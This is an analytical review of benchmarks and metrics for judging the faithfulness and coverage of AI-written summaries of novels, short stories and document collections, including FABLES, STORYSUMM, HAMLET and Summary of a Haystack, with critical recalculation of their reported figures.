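The new detector was tested on 950 summaries of chapters from BookSum, a collection of classics with study-guide summaries. Chapters in the collection average about 5,100 tokens, so the texts were much shorter than novels. In about half of the summaries, GPT-4o had either added an invented sentence or rewritten one to contradict the original. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4o-mini. AlignScore did little better than chance.

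The new detector's lead over GPT-4o-mini is doubtful because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Calculating balanced accuracy from the paper's precision and recall gives the published 57.4% for GPT-4o-mini, but only about 58.5% for the new detector. If this calculation is correct, the lead is about one percentage point rather than the reported ten.

The detector may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing. The edited summaries were slightly more predictable to a language model than the originals. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the edits were good, but it could also mean that the inserted sentences differed in style from the human ones around them. Testing the detector without the chapters would show whether it was using them. Its clearest advantage is speed, since it processes about 19 summaries per second, compared with 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini.

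The same experiment included RefChecker, which splits a text into triplets such as "Darcy – pays – Wickham" and checks each one. *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection* (2024), which introduced RefChecker, found that triplets worked better on its benchmark than whole responses, sentences or smaller claims. On the chapter summaries, however, RefChecker with GPT-4o-mini scored 54.0%, lower than the same model did when it judged each summary in one go. Splitting a text more finely therefore doesn't always help, and one reason may be that errors accumulate.

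Splitting the source into passages doesn't remove the effect of length either. *Luna* (2024) describes a detector that splits long inputs and makes predictions about small parts of the answer. On questions about full legal contracts, all the detectors tested got worse as the text grew longer. At 16,000 tokens, the detectors based on GPT-3.5 failed completely, while Luna kept 68% of its performance. A version of Luna that made one prediction per answer declined more, so predicting on smaller parts helped here.

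### When passages are enough

Checking selected passages is enough when the search can find a short passage that settles the claim. Mrs Reynolds's job at Pemberley is easy to check this way, as are most names, places and single events. Research reports are probably also easier to check than novels, because they usually state their findings outright.

A few passages can't show that something never happens in a book. In FABLES, a reader rejected as unfaithful the claim that a character in R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface* confronts the woman who sold her dead daughter's manuscript, because the confrontation never takes place. Another difficulty is style. One reader told Kim and colleagues that an accurate citation for claims about style would be the whole book.

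When a model checks claims against selected passages, its acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. In NoCha, 77% of the claims that GPT-4o accepted with five passages were true, about the same as with the whole book (76%). Its rejections were right only 58% of the time with five passages, compared with 77% with the whole book. In FABLES, about 94% of the claims that GPT-4 Turbo accepted were faithful, both with passages retrieved by BM25 and with the whole book, though 90.5% of all the claims were faithful.

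A developer could check claims against passages first and send only the rejected ones to a judge with the whole book. In FABLES, this would have cut the number of whole-book checks from 723 to 260. But 28 of the 69 unfaithful claims would have passed the first check and never reached the whole-book judge.

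## Which false claims get past readers and automatic metrics?

Even judges with the whole book missed many of the unfaithful claims in FABLES, so it helps to know what such claims have in common. Kim and colleagues labeled 205 claims that readers had rejected, leaving out 42 unclear cases. Some claims had more than one label, so the percentages below are shares of labels.

| Subject of the claim | Share | Example of a false claim | Reader's objection |
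|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character, place or relationship | 38.6% | Phillip Hardwicke, believed dead, turns out to be alive | Bella Hardwicke is the one who is alive |
| Event | 31.5% | Maggie reunites with her old friends, who are retired spies | She doesn't reunite with them |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | Alan Bushy becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous | He becomes a suspect because he abused his ex-girlfriend |
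| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The narrative switches between worlds or viewpoints | Almost all of it follows one character |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Justine feels guilty about Amy's death | She doesn't |

Several of these claims are nearly right. The first has the correct surname and the correct twist, and Alan Bushy really is a suspect.

Kim and colleagues also recorded what it took to refute each claim. One step was enough for 36.8% of them. For example, a summary of Emma Cline's *The Guest* put a gathering at Victor's house, but in the book it is at Helen's. Another 50.2% needed indirect reasoning, either in several steps or by arguing that nothing in the book supports the claim. One such claim was that Alex and Jack, also in *The Guest*, bond over their shared experiences. The reader rejected it because Jack comes from a wealthy home and Alex has no such comforts. The rest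 depended on personal judgment (7.2%) or on information from outside the book (5.7%), such as the fact that *Wildfire* is the second novel in its series, not the first.

One step refuted 46.5% of the false claims about events but only 16.7% of those about the book as a whole. In about a fifth of all cases, the reader objected that nothing in the book supported the claim.

### What the judges missed

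The most common mistakes by Claude 3 Opus, the best judge in FABLES, involved information outside the narrative (23.1%), common-sense reasoning (20.5%) and confusion about characters (12.8%). These percentages fit 9, 8 and 5 mistakes out of 39, so the first two categories differ by only one mistake and their order means little.

Of the 28 unfaithful claims that Opus accepted, 75% needed indirect reasoning, compared with 62.8% of all unfaithful claims about the same seven books. Kim and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with such reasoning. They may well be right, but the difference amounts to only three or four of the 28 claims.

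The overlap between the judges is stronger evidence that some claims are especially hard to reject. GPT-4 Turbo also accepted 24 of those 28 claims. It missed 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims overall, so if the two judges had made their mistakes independently, they would have shared only about 17. An editor who checked every claim that either judge flagged would have found 45 errors, compared with 41 using Opus alone, but would probably have had more false alarms to check.

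GPT-4 Turbo did worst on its own summaries, where it caught 3 of 17 unfaithful claims, compared with 25 of 52 in the other models' summaries. Opus caught 9 of the same 17, so more of them could be detected.

GPT-4 Turbo made some obvious errors as a summariser. Its summary of Carissa Broadbent's fantasy romance *Six Scorched Roses* includes a storyline about an Instagram influencer, a TikTok creator and two other social media users. The model apparently invented them from a mention of the author's social media accounts at the back of the book. The reader objected that the novel isn't set in the modern world. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo caught an average of 29% of the unfaithful claims about this novel, and Opus caught 67%.

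All of these figures cover only errors that a reader noticed. If the reader missed an error, the claim counts as faithful, and a judge that correctly flags it is scored as wrong.

### Errors in stories of less than a page

For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah and colleagues took 32 amateur stories from two Reddit forums and had three models summarise each one in a paragraph. The stories average only 767 words, so several groups of people could reread them to look for missed errors, which would be too expensive with 26 novels. A person can reread each story in minutes, and it fits easily into a model's context window, so length can't explain the errors that people and models missed.

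The researchers first compared workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with freelancers from Upwork. Four people from each site judged whole summaries, and a summary passed if at least three of the four accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork freelancers 64%, and the researchers themselves 45%. The comparison probably covered only 33 summaries by older models, because the 64% and 45% figures match the paper's results for those. Across all 96 summaries, the researchers passed 55%.

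Subbiah and colleagues hired three annotators on Upwork to produce the main labels. All three had passed a short test on a story whose narrator turns out to be dead. The annotators explained every rejection, and a summary counted as faulty if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. They reached a kappa of 0.85 but still missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries.

High agreement between annotators, as measured by kappa, doesn't rule out a mistake that they all make. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her a Karen, but the summary says the first man did both. The error is obvious once someone points it out, but a reader who remembers the rejection and the insult can easily accept the sentence. If all three annotators accept it, they will agree perfectly on a false claim.

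### What the other protocols caught

The researchers compared these labels with two other sets. For the first, three of them judged each summary as a whole. All three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and they discussed every disagreement until they agreed. This took about ten hours.

For the second, GPT-4 suggested several possible errors in each summary, and three new Upwork annotators considered the suggestions before giving their own verdict. The prompt did not let GPT-4 answer that a summary had no errors, so some of its suggestions were bound to be wrong. In one story, a woman named Margaret Scott curses the father of the narrator, Hope. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call Hope a victim of the curse. The annotators agreed with GPT-4, although Hope says in the story that Margaret cursed her to this life.

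The researchers merged the labels by accepting every error that they or the first annotators had found. They reviewed the errors flagged by the GPT-4 method by hand and removed the false alarms. Some counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Protocol | Kappa | Summaries flagged | Counted as faulty after merging | Found by this protocol alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 35 | 2 |
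| Researchers, with discussion | 0.27 | 43 | 43 | 4 |
| New annotators with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 65 | 50 | 6 |

The group that agreed most found the fewest faulty summaries, so a high kappa is poor evidence that a group found most of the errors. Disagreement isn't a sign of quality either, since people usually agree less when they judge whole summaries. The first two protocols have no false alarms in the table only because the merging rule accepted everything they flagged.

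The merged labels may still miss some faulty summaries. The annotators found 35 and the researchers 43, with 24 in common. If the two groups had found errors independently, this overlap would imply about 63 faulty summaries (35 × 43 ÷ 24), close to the 60 in the merged set. However, both groups probably found the same obvious errors and missed some of the same subtle ones, which would make the true number higher than this estimate.

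Help from a model can also make people worse at judging whether a summary is faithful. On the 33 summaries by older models, four Upwork annotators without help caught 5 of the 15 summaries with hard errors. Another four, who first read Claude's critique of each summary, caught only 2. They also rejected 3 of the 8 faithful summaries, while the unaided group accepted all 8. The numbers are small, but the annotators seem to have trusted the critiques too much. Several suggestions from GPT-4 worked better, as long as someone checked the results.

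### How the automatic metrics did

Subbiah and colleagues tested several automatic graders against the merged labels. They called a faulty summary easy if all three human protocols had caught it, and hard otherwise. One grader followed the FABLES procedure, in which GPT-4 checks each claim and the summary passes only if every claim does. The simpler graders asked a model for one verdict on the whole summary, with or without having it write a few sentences of reasoning first.

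| Method | Easy ones caught (of 20) | Hard ones caught (of 40) | Faithful summaries accepted (of 36) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, claim by claim | 14 | 21 | 26 | 65.3% |
| GPT-4, one verdict | 11 | 10 | 29 | 57.8% |
| Claude 3, reasoning first | 4 | 5 | 35 | 56.1% |
| Claude 3, one verdict | 4 | 1 | 36 | 54.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 4 | 1 | 35 | 52.8% |
| MiniCheck | 16 | 32 | 5 | 46.9% |

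The claim-by-claim method did best overall, but it missed 19 of the 40 hard cases. It also missed 6 of the 20 easy ones, which every human protocol had caught. GPT-4 caught 21 faulty summaries, but only 5 when asked to reason first. MiniCheck caught the most, but only because it rejected nearly everything.

Two other trained models, AlignScore and UniEval, needed a cut-off score to separate faithful from faulty summaries. The researchers chose the cut-offs on summaries by older models, where UniEval had a balanced accuracy of 69.2% and AlignScore 63.3%. On summaries by newer models, both fell to about 54%. No method reached 70% on either group.

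The choice of human labels changes how good a metric looks. Against the first annotators' labels, the claim-by-claim method scored 67.1% and the researchers 68.7%. On those labels alone, GPT-4 might have seemed about as good as an expert. Against the merged labels, the method scored 65.3% and the researchers 85.8%. This gap is probably too large, because the merged set includes the researchers' own labels. Still, the first comparison had penalised the researchers for finding 19 errors that the annotators had missed.

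Zhang and colleagues warn of the same problem in rankings of metrics. If annotators tolerate small errors, a metric that also lets them through can rank first without detecting more errors than other metrics.

### Two misread stories

In one STORYSUMM story, a man asks a woman to be his valentine and spends the next day dreaming about her. He repeatedly says that her heart is his. He cooks pasta and lays a white rose by the plate. When she arrives, she is puzzled to see only one plate. He stabs her, taking care not to damage her heart, and then eats the heart, as he has done with a different woman every year.

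All three summaries report the killing. Claude 2's begins with a man who "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day", and the annotators accepted this even though he is luring a victim. ChatGPT's says he prepares a meal for the victim, an error that only the researchers caught. The single plate shows that the meal is for him.

Paragraphs near the start of the story seem to support both sentences. The man does dream about the woman, and he does cook before she comes to dinner. An annotator who compares the summary with those paragraphs will find that they match. But later events change what the dreaming and cooking mean, so the annotator has to reread the opening with the ending in mind.

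In another story, the narrator visits their mother's grave and remembers her as a sweet woman with a witty sense of humour. The mother's voice answers with insults and complaints. The narrator laughs, tells her that she is "telling a different story", and says that at least she can't hurt them or Hector any more. The mother was cruel, and the narrator's fond description was ironic or untrue.

Three models wrongly described the conversation as happy. Davinci-3 wrote that the mother still has plenty of wit, and ChatGPT and Claude 2 wrote that the narrator finds comfort in talking to her. A checker that looks for supporting evidence will find sweet memories, a laugh and a smile. Comparing the three summaries would not have exposed the mistake, because all three models made it.

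Other hard errors don't involve tone or a late twist. In one story, the narrator, Jane, throws tracking devices out of a car window, but the summary says she forces Margot to do it. Subbiah and colleagues observe that easy errors tend to concern central events, while hard ones often concern minor details or slight changes of meaning.

Newer models' errors may also be harder to detect. By the first annotators' labels, 6 of the 15 faulty summaries by older models were hard cases, compared with 15 of the 20 by newer ones. The difference is smaller in the merged labels, at 15 of 25 for older models and 25 of 35 for newer ones. The two groups of models summarised different stories, which could account for some of the difference.

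### Are these errors or interpretations?

One could object that the annotators read the stories differently rather than missing errors. The Valentine's narrator says he will find "a new love" in 11 months, so some readers would consider it fair for a summary to say he dreams of finding love.

Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, take this objection seriously. Two of the researchers went back to STORYSUMM and marked each sentence as objective or subjective. Most of the unfaithful sentences were also subjective. They found four sources of ambiguity:

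- The summary uses a word whose meaning only partly matches the story's wording.
- It assumes a small detail that the story doesn't state.
- It leaves out an important cause.
- It states outright something that the story only implies. In one story, strange figures take a man away in a beam of light, and the summary calls them aliens.

The first type was the most common and the last was the rarest, so most of the ambiguity came from careless summarising rather than from the stories' deliberate mysteries. However, the researchers identified these types by reading the annotators' disagreements, so some overlap between "subjective" and "unfaithful" was likely from the start.

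People also write ambiguous summaries. Graduate students summarised 15 of the stories, and all three annotators agreed on 76% of the sentences, compared with 73% for the models' summaries. The difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite doubtful sentences to stay closer to the story. For the alien abduction, the rewrite described the figures without saying what they were. All three annotators agreed with each other on 36% of the original sentences and 57% of the rewritten ones. At least two of them accepted 20% of the originals and 89% of the rewrites.

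The last result best answers the objection. If the original sentences had been matters of taste, we would expect annotators to accept about half of them, but they rejected most. Many of the sentences seem to have been wrong or misleading, even if the annotators did not all agree. The other examples above also leave little room for interpretation, since whether Jane throws the devices herself is a matter of fact.

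The objection still has some force because the annotators disagreed about 43% of the sentences even after rewriting, although some of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness. A benchmark that allows only two labels will count a defensible reading as an error, and a metric may score lower for accepting it. Reporting disputed claims separately would make the scores easier to interpret. An editor can often avoid the dispute by choosing the more literal wording.

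### Newer metrics

The same rewriting method can serve as a metric if every sentence the model changes counts as flagged. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it had a balanced accuracy of about 67 to 68% against STORYSUMM's faithfulness labels, depending on the prompt. These scores are for single sentences, so they aren't comparable with the earlier scores for whole summaries. With the prompt that covered both unfaithful and ambiguous wording, Claude rewrote 341 of the 568 sentences, so many that an editor might as well check the whole summary.

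Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, tried to catch errors about characters, which made up the largest group in FABLES. Their metric, NarrativeFactScore, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini extracts relationships from each scene several times, such as "Frodo fears Sauron", and a program keeps those that recur often enough. It also links different names for the same character.
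2. The model splits the summary into small facts.
3. For each fact, a search finds the most similar scene and the three most relevant relationships.
4. The model judges the fact against this evidence, and the score is the share of facts that pass.

In an example from *The Lord of the Rings*, a summary says that Sauron is pursuing Gandalf, when he is actually pursuing Frodo, who has the Ring. A model judge that wasn't given the characters' relationships scored the summary 100%, while NarrativeFactScore scored it 75%.

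The table shows Spearman correlations with human factuality scores. FActScore is an older metric that also splits texts into small facts and checks them against retrieved passages.

| Metric | STORYSUMM | FABLES |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeFactScore | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Same, without the relationships | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Same, with relationships extracted in one step | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| FActScore | 0.19 | 0.16 |
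| ROUGE-L | 0.31 | −0.18 |

The metric performed worse with relationships extracted in a single step than with none, presumably because too many of them were wrong. Extracting them repeatedly helped, but Jeong and colleagues overstate the result when they call the final correlations strong. A correlation of 0.47 gives only a rough ranking of summaries, and it doesn't measure how many false claims the metric caught.

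The list of relationships could help with a story like the one about the cruel mother, because it might record that she hurt her children. But this only comes out late in the story, and the program discards relationships that don't recur often enough, so it might leave out her cruelty and still show her as sweet.

These tests used models from 2024, and current ones may do better. STORYSUMM's labels are public, so a fair test of current models would need new stories, with summaries that people have checked in several rounds.

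## How can a grader tell what a summary leaves out?

A faithfulness check starts from a claim in the summary, but an omission leaves no claim to check, so the grader has to know the source well enough to notice what is missing. The grader also has to decide whether the missing content matters, because a summary is supposed to leave out nearly everything. The summaries in FABLES averaged 594 tokens and the books 121,467, or about one summary token for every 200 in the book. Even people who know a novel equally well and agree on its facts can disagree about which ones belong in the summary.

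### Counting what people choose to include

*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed finding what a summary leaves out by comparing it with several other summaries of the same source. Several people summarise the source, and an annotator lists the facts in their summaries. Each fact's weight is the number of summaries that include it. In one example, all four summaries of a set of news articles said that two Libyans had been accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that fact had a weight of 4. Three gave the date of the indictment, so the date had a weight of 3. The method is known as the pyramid because few facts appear in every summary and many appear in only one. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total possible with the same number of facts. If its three facts have weights of 4, 3 and 1, and the three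 heaviest facts in the pyramid have weights of 4, 4 and 3, it scores 8 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.73.

A summary's pyramid score depends on how many human summaries it is compared with. One human summary of articles about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three others but 0.52 against nine. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that a reliable pyramid needs at least five summaries, and theirs were only 100 words long. For an average novel, five people would spend more than 30 hours in total reading before writing anything. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) attributes attempts to automate the method to its cost and the expertise it requires. The score also doesn't account for length, so a summary containing only the most heavily weighted fact would get a perfect 1.

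### What readers missed in FABLES

Kim and colleagues used a less laborious method. They sorted the omissions that FABLES readers had mentioned in their general comments into five kinds. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that drew a complaint.

| Model | Claims per summary | Any omission | Events | Details | Characters | Relationships | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
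| Claude 3 Opus | 22.9 | 52% | 33% | 17% | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 26.2 | 65% | 38% | 35% | 8% | 12% | 4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.5 | 65% | 38% | 38% | 23% | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7 | 81% | 58% | 38% | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.2 | 85% | 65% | 35% | 8% | 12% | 15% |

A missing "detail" could be serious. One summary of *Divine Rivals* left out the revelation that the heroine's anonymous correspondent, Carver, is her rival Roman. Other readers noted that summaries omitted a novel's main antagonists, or the recurring use of water, pools and beaches as metaphors.

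A model's share of faithful claims was a poor guide to how often its summaries left things out. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share, but readers found omissions in many more of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. Mixtral had the lowest share and did as well as GPT-4 on omissions. Length may explain part of this, because GPT-4 and Mixtral made the most claims per summary. But Claude 3 Opus made about as many claims as GPT-3.5 Turbo and drew far fewer complaints about omissions, so it was probably better at choosing what to include.

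These percentages count complaints, so they don't measure how much was missing. Readers did not try to list every omission, and usually only one person judged each book. Comparing several models' summaries would not reliably reveal the remaining omissions either, because they can all miss the same thing. One reader remarked that all the summaries of a book had ignored the importance of a character's family.

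Readers also complained about emphasis. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which received the books in the longest chunks, sometimes gave too much space to the ending and too little to the beginning. This affected at least 20% of Claude's summaries (about five) and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's (about two). Kim and colleagues suspect a problem with processing long inputs, but these counts are small, and one reader made the same complaint about Mixtral, which received the books in small chunks.

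### Having a model list the key facts

Deng and colleagues replaced the reader's sense of what matters with a list written by GPT-4o. Their framework, HAMLET, has five steps:

1. A program cuts 16 novels into 407 chunks of about 4,000 tokens.
2. GPT-4o arranges the key facts of each chunk in a tree. The root is the main idea, the branches are the events or ideas that develop it, and the leaves are details. Each chunk gets one tree for the plot and another for themes and deeper meaning.
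3. GPT-4o checks the facts and removes any that are unsupported, speculative or trivial. This cut 22% of them, including 30% of the leaves, and left 22,333.
4. GPT-4o writes a question about each tree. The model under test receives the whole novel and answers the question with a short summary.
5. GPT-4o marks which key facts the answer includes and whether the chunk supports each sentence.

An answer receives two scores at each level of the tree:

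> Recall = key facts at that level that the answer includes ÷ all key facts at that level
>
> Faithfulness = supported sentences matched to that level ÷ all sentences matched to that level

Sentences that match no key fact form a separate group with its own faithfulness score.

For an invented example, take the letter in *Pride and Prejudice* that reveals Darcy's part in Lydia's marriage. Its tree might look like this:

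| Root | Branches | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy secretly arranges Lydia's marriage to Wickham | He finds the couple in London | Mrs Younge tells him where they are; Lydia refuses to leave Wickham |
| | He pays Wickham to marry her | He settles Wickham's debts; he buys him a commission |
| | He lets Mr Gardiner take the credit | Mr Gardiner accepts unwillingly; Mrs Gardiner tells Elizabeth the truth |

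Suppose that a model answers:

> Darcy secretly arranged Lydia's marriage to Wickham. He found the couple in London, settled Wickham's debts and paid him to marry her. He did it to please Mr Bennet.

The answer includes the root, two of the three branches and one of the six leaves, so recall is 100%, 67% and 17%. Over the whole tree, recall is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%. The letter supports the first two sentences, so faithfulness is 100% at all three levels. The last sentence is false and matches no key fact, so faithfulness is 0% for the separate group. Over all three sentences, faithfulness is 67%.

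The example also shows a weakness of the root score. If the question were "How did Darcy secretly arrange Lydia's marriage to Wickham?", a model could include the root fact just by repeating the question. Some of HAMLET's questions do reveal much of the answer. One asks for a summary of Holmes's evening at a bar, his health incident, a medical appointment and the team's commitment to a crime-writers' convention.

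### What HAMLET found

Three graduate students checked 600 grading decisions of each of two kinds: whether an answer included a key fact, and whether the text supported a sentence (faithfulness). GPT-4o matched their labels 98.1% of the time on key facts and 91.6% on faithfulness, while crowdworkers matched them 86.8% and 67.8% of the time. An older method that gave GPT-4o the full book reached only 52.9% on faithfulness and cost $10.50, compared with $0.53 for HAMLET. These results are strong evidence that a model can find listed facts in a short answer.

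The main results cover six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These are their average recall scores:

| Level | Themes and meaning | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 85% | 87% |
| Branch | 50% | 52% |
| Leaf | 17% | 25% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models struggle with fine detail. This may be true, but the models were writing summaries, and a good summary omits most details. The average tree has about 16 leaves, and an answer that included them all would have perfect recall but might be tedious to read.

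The faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret because the model under test had read the whole novel, while the grader saw only one chunk. A true statement from another chapter could therefore count as an error. The chunk supported only 45% to 64% of the sentences, depending on the model and type of question, and in 95% of the errors, the answer included something that was not in the chunk.

Recall of plot facts also varied with position, averaging 47% in the last fifth of the novels and 38 to 40% in each of the other four fifths. On average, recall was no better for the opening than for the middle, although Deng and colleagues describe the pattern as models losing track of the middle. The higher recall at the end fits what the FABLES readers noticed about endings, and the evidence for it comes from many more examples.

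### Who decides which facts are key?

In HAMLET, GPT-4o selected and filtered the facts, wrote the questions and graded the answers. It was also one of the models tested, and it had the highest average of recall and faithfulness, at 0.463 compared with 0.430 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These overlapping roles make its overall lead less convincing, since a model might do well on a list of facts it selected itself. The recall scores show little sign of this, though, as Claude was slightly ahead (0.403 to 0.398).

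The graduate students also reviewed the filter's decisions on 1,185 facts. They agreed with GPT-4o on 99.3% of the facts it had accepted as supported by the text and 90.3% of those it had accepted as significant. This check can find trivial facts in a tree, but it can't find important facts that GPT-4o never listed.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o judged importance from one chunk at a time. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Frank Churchill goes to London, apparently just for a haircut. Much later, the reader learns that he is secretly engaged to Jane Fairfax and bought the piano that arrived for her soon after his trip. A model given only the haircut chapter could reasonably discard the trip as trivial. The trees also average 27 facts each, all weighted equally, so a quiet dinner can count as much as the climax. Deng and colleagues plan to try weighting facts by significance.

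The pyramid method avoids both problems because its weights come from people who have read the whole source. Researchers can also plant the facts in advance or ask experts for a checklist, but neither helps a developer who has just received a new novel.

### Turning key facts into questions

It isn't always clear where one fact ends and the next begins. *QAPyramid* (2024) considers earlier definitions of a single fact ambiguous and bases its own on questions and answers. Graders can also use questions to assess a summary without a reference summary.

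Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, use questions in both directions. To test coverage, a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the key information in the source, then tries to answer them from the summary alone:

> Coverage = questions that the summary can answer ÷ all questions from the source

To test consistency, the model writes 4 to 10 questions from the summary, together with the summary's answers. It then answers the same questions from the source, and a program scores the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1. Pairs that score 0.6 or less count as zero, and the consistency score is the average over all pairs.

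Coverage is the share of questions a summary answers, rightly or wrongly, so a summary that answers seven of ten has a coverage of 0.70. A summary in which Bingley pays Wickham to marry Lydia gets credit for answering "Who pays Wickham?", although the correct answer is Darcy. The consistency test can detect this mistake because "Bingley" doesn't match "Darcy". But if the program compares words, it will also treat "Mrs Gardiner" and "Elizabeth's aunt" as a mismatch, although they are the same person.

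An editor can use unanswered questions to find what a summary might be missing. Nguyen and colleagues had a model revise its summary by instructing it to answer such questions. For patent summaries that started with low coverage, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.79. The evaluator's settings made its output almost deterministic, so it probably graded the revised summaries with the same questions the model had been told to answer. The improvement may therefore be smaller than it looks.

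The questions can also leave things out. If none asks who the murderer is, a summary that omits the murderer loses no points. Human evaluators judged that 92% of the questions asked for key information, but that only 60% of the question sets covered every key aspect of the source.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The highest correlations they highlight are 0.738 for coverage, on patents, and 0.683 for consistency, on news articles. Neither shows that the method works on long documents, because the news articles were short and the patent test used only abstracts and claims. The patent figure is also consistent with a ranking of only five systems in which eight of the ten pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking. The result for government reports, the longest sources in the study, is more relevant. Coverage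 reached 0.515 on these, which for 12 systems means that about 50 of the 66 pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking.

### Asking for a score directly

In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also asked three models to rate coverage directly from 1 to 5 and briefly explain each rating. On the government reports, the individual models' taus were −0.06, −0.14 and −0.31, and combining their ratings raised tau to 0.02 at most. Another version of the rating, reported in a separate table, reached 0.36, which was not statistically significant.

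The paper contrasts these results with a tau of 0.58 for BLANC, an older metric that measures how much a summary helps a language model guess words removed from the source, but in the paper's table BLANC has that score on the scientific papers and only 0.39 on the government reports. The metric that scored 0.58 on the government reports is SummaC-CV, the trained version of the sentence-matching method described earlier. That was the best of 20 conventional scores on these reports, but SummaC-CV scored only 0.09 for coverage on the scientific papers. On this evidence, choosing either metric for a new kind of document would be risky.

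The two papers share their test data and two of their models, which allows a closer comparison of questions with direct ratings. The table shows the coverage taus for the larger shared model, Linkbricks-V6-32B.

| Source | Direct rating | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reddit posts | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Patents (abstracts and claims) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Scientific papers | 0.15 | 0.44 |
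| Government reports | −0.14 | 0.52 |

Direct ratings did better on the three shorter kinds of source, and questions did better on the two longer ones. With the smaller shared model, Llama 3.1 8B, questions did better only on the government reports (0.24 to −0.06). Nguyen and colleagues attribute the direct ratings' poor performance on those reports to the reports' length. Length can't fully explain it, because Linkbricks-V6-32B's direct ratings of accuracy on the same reports had a tau of 0.66. A majority vote of the three models also reached 0.53 for coverage on the scientific papers, which were about as long.

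The reports may not be very long. Both papers give the reports' average length as about 27,600 words, but they also give an average of 105 words for news summaries that are normally a single sentence. Both figures look like character counts. If so, the reports average about 4,600 words, far less than a novel.

A better explanation is that the two methods give the model different tasks. To rate coverage directly, the model has to decide what matters in a report, notice what is missing from the summary and turn its impression into a number. With questions, it decides what matters first, then looks for one answer at a time in the short summary. The resulting score is a share of important points. The human scores for these two kinds of source are also shares of important points, since both of the 2026 papers measure coverage with the relevance scores from *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive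 Summarization?*

Direct ratings may also be too similar to tell the systems apart. When Nguyen and colleagues had models rate new summaries of news, papers and patents, the average coverage rating was between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5 for every collection. This explanation is tentative because the government-report comparison involves only 12 systems and 17 documents.

Neither paper tested novels. Twelve questions about an average novel would be about one per 10,000 tokens, so a grader would need many more to notice a missing subplot. Someone who had read the book would still have to check that the questions were the right ones.

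## How are syntheses of many documents graded?

A novel usually gives one version of events, but a set of medical reports may state the same finding ten times, contradict it in the eleventh report and limit it to patients under 40 in the twelfth. A good synthesis merges the repetitions, mentions the disagreement and keeps the limit. It should also cite the right documents, because a reader who doubts a statement can't search a hundred reports for its source. Graders therefore often score citations as well as faithfulness and coverage.

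People who already know the source are also harder to find, because many people read a new novel for pleasure but hardly anyone has read a particular set of a hundred documents. Researchers have dealt with this by writing the documents themselves or by choosing collections that experts had already summarised as part of their work.

### Planting the facts

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, built collections of about 100 documents whose contents they knew in advance:

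1. A language model proposes subtopics for a topic. If the topic is three students preparing for an exam, one subtopic might be how to manage stress.
2. The model writes several specific facts for each subtopic, which the paper calls insights. Each should include a number, a date or a name, and belong to only one subtopic.
3. For each document, a program picks a random set of insights, and a model writes a news article or conversation of about 750 words that includes them all. Each insight appears in at least five documents.
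4. A model checks that the documents contain the insights they should, and rewrites those that don't. In the news articles, it also removes insights that don't belong there.

The researchers made ten collections, which average 93,000 tokens and 62 insights. The system under test receives a question about one subtopic and is told how many bullet points to write in answer, citing the documents that support each one. The grader needs only the summary and the program's record of which insights went into which documents.

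Laban and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a summary about exam stress.

| Planted insight | Documents containing it | Documents cited | Coverage | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study (the Pomodoro technique) | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 100 | 29 |
| The meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 50 | 73 |
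| Ten minutes of deep breathing before bed | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | None | 0 | – |

An insight scores 100 if the summary covers it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. The summary names the app but not the 15 minutes, so it scores 50. For the Pomodoro technique, the summary should have given five citations, but it gives two, and only one of those is right. Precision is therefore 50% and recall 20%, for an F1 of 29.

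- The coverage score is (100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 50.
- The citation score averages only the covered insights: (29 + 73) ÷ 2 = 51.
- The joint score multiplies coverage by citation F1 for each insight, then averages: (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0) ÷ 3 = 21.8.

The summary's third bullet point, about keeping a structured schedule, matches none of the planted insights. It doesn't lower any of the scores, and a made-up statement in its place wouldn't either.

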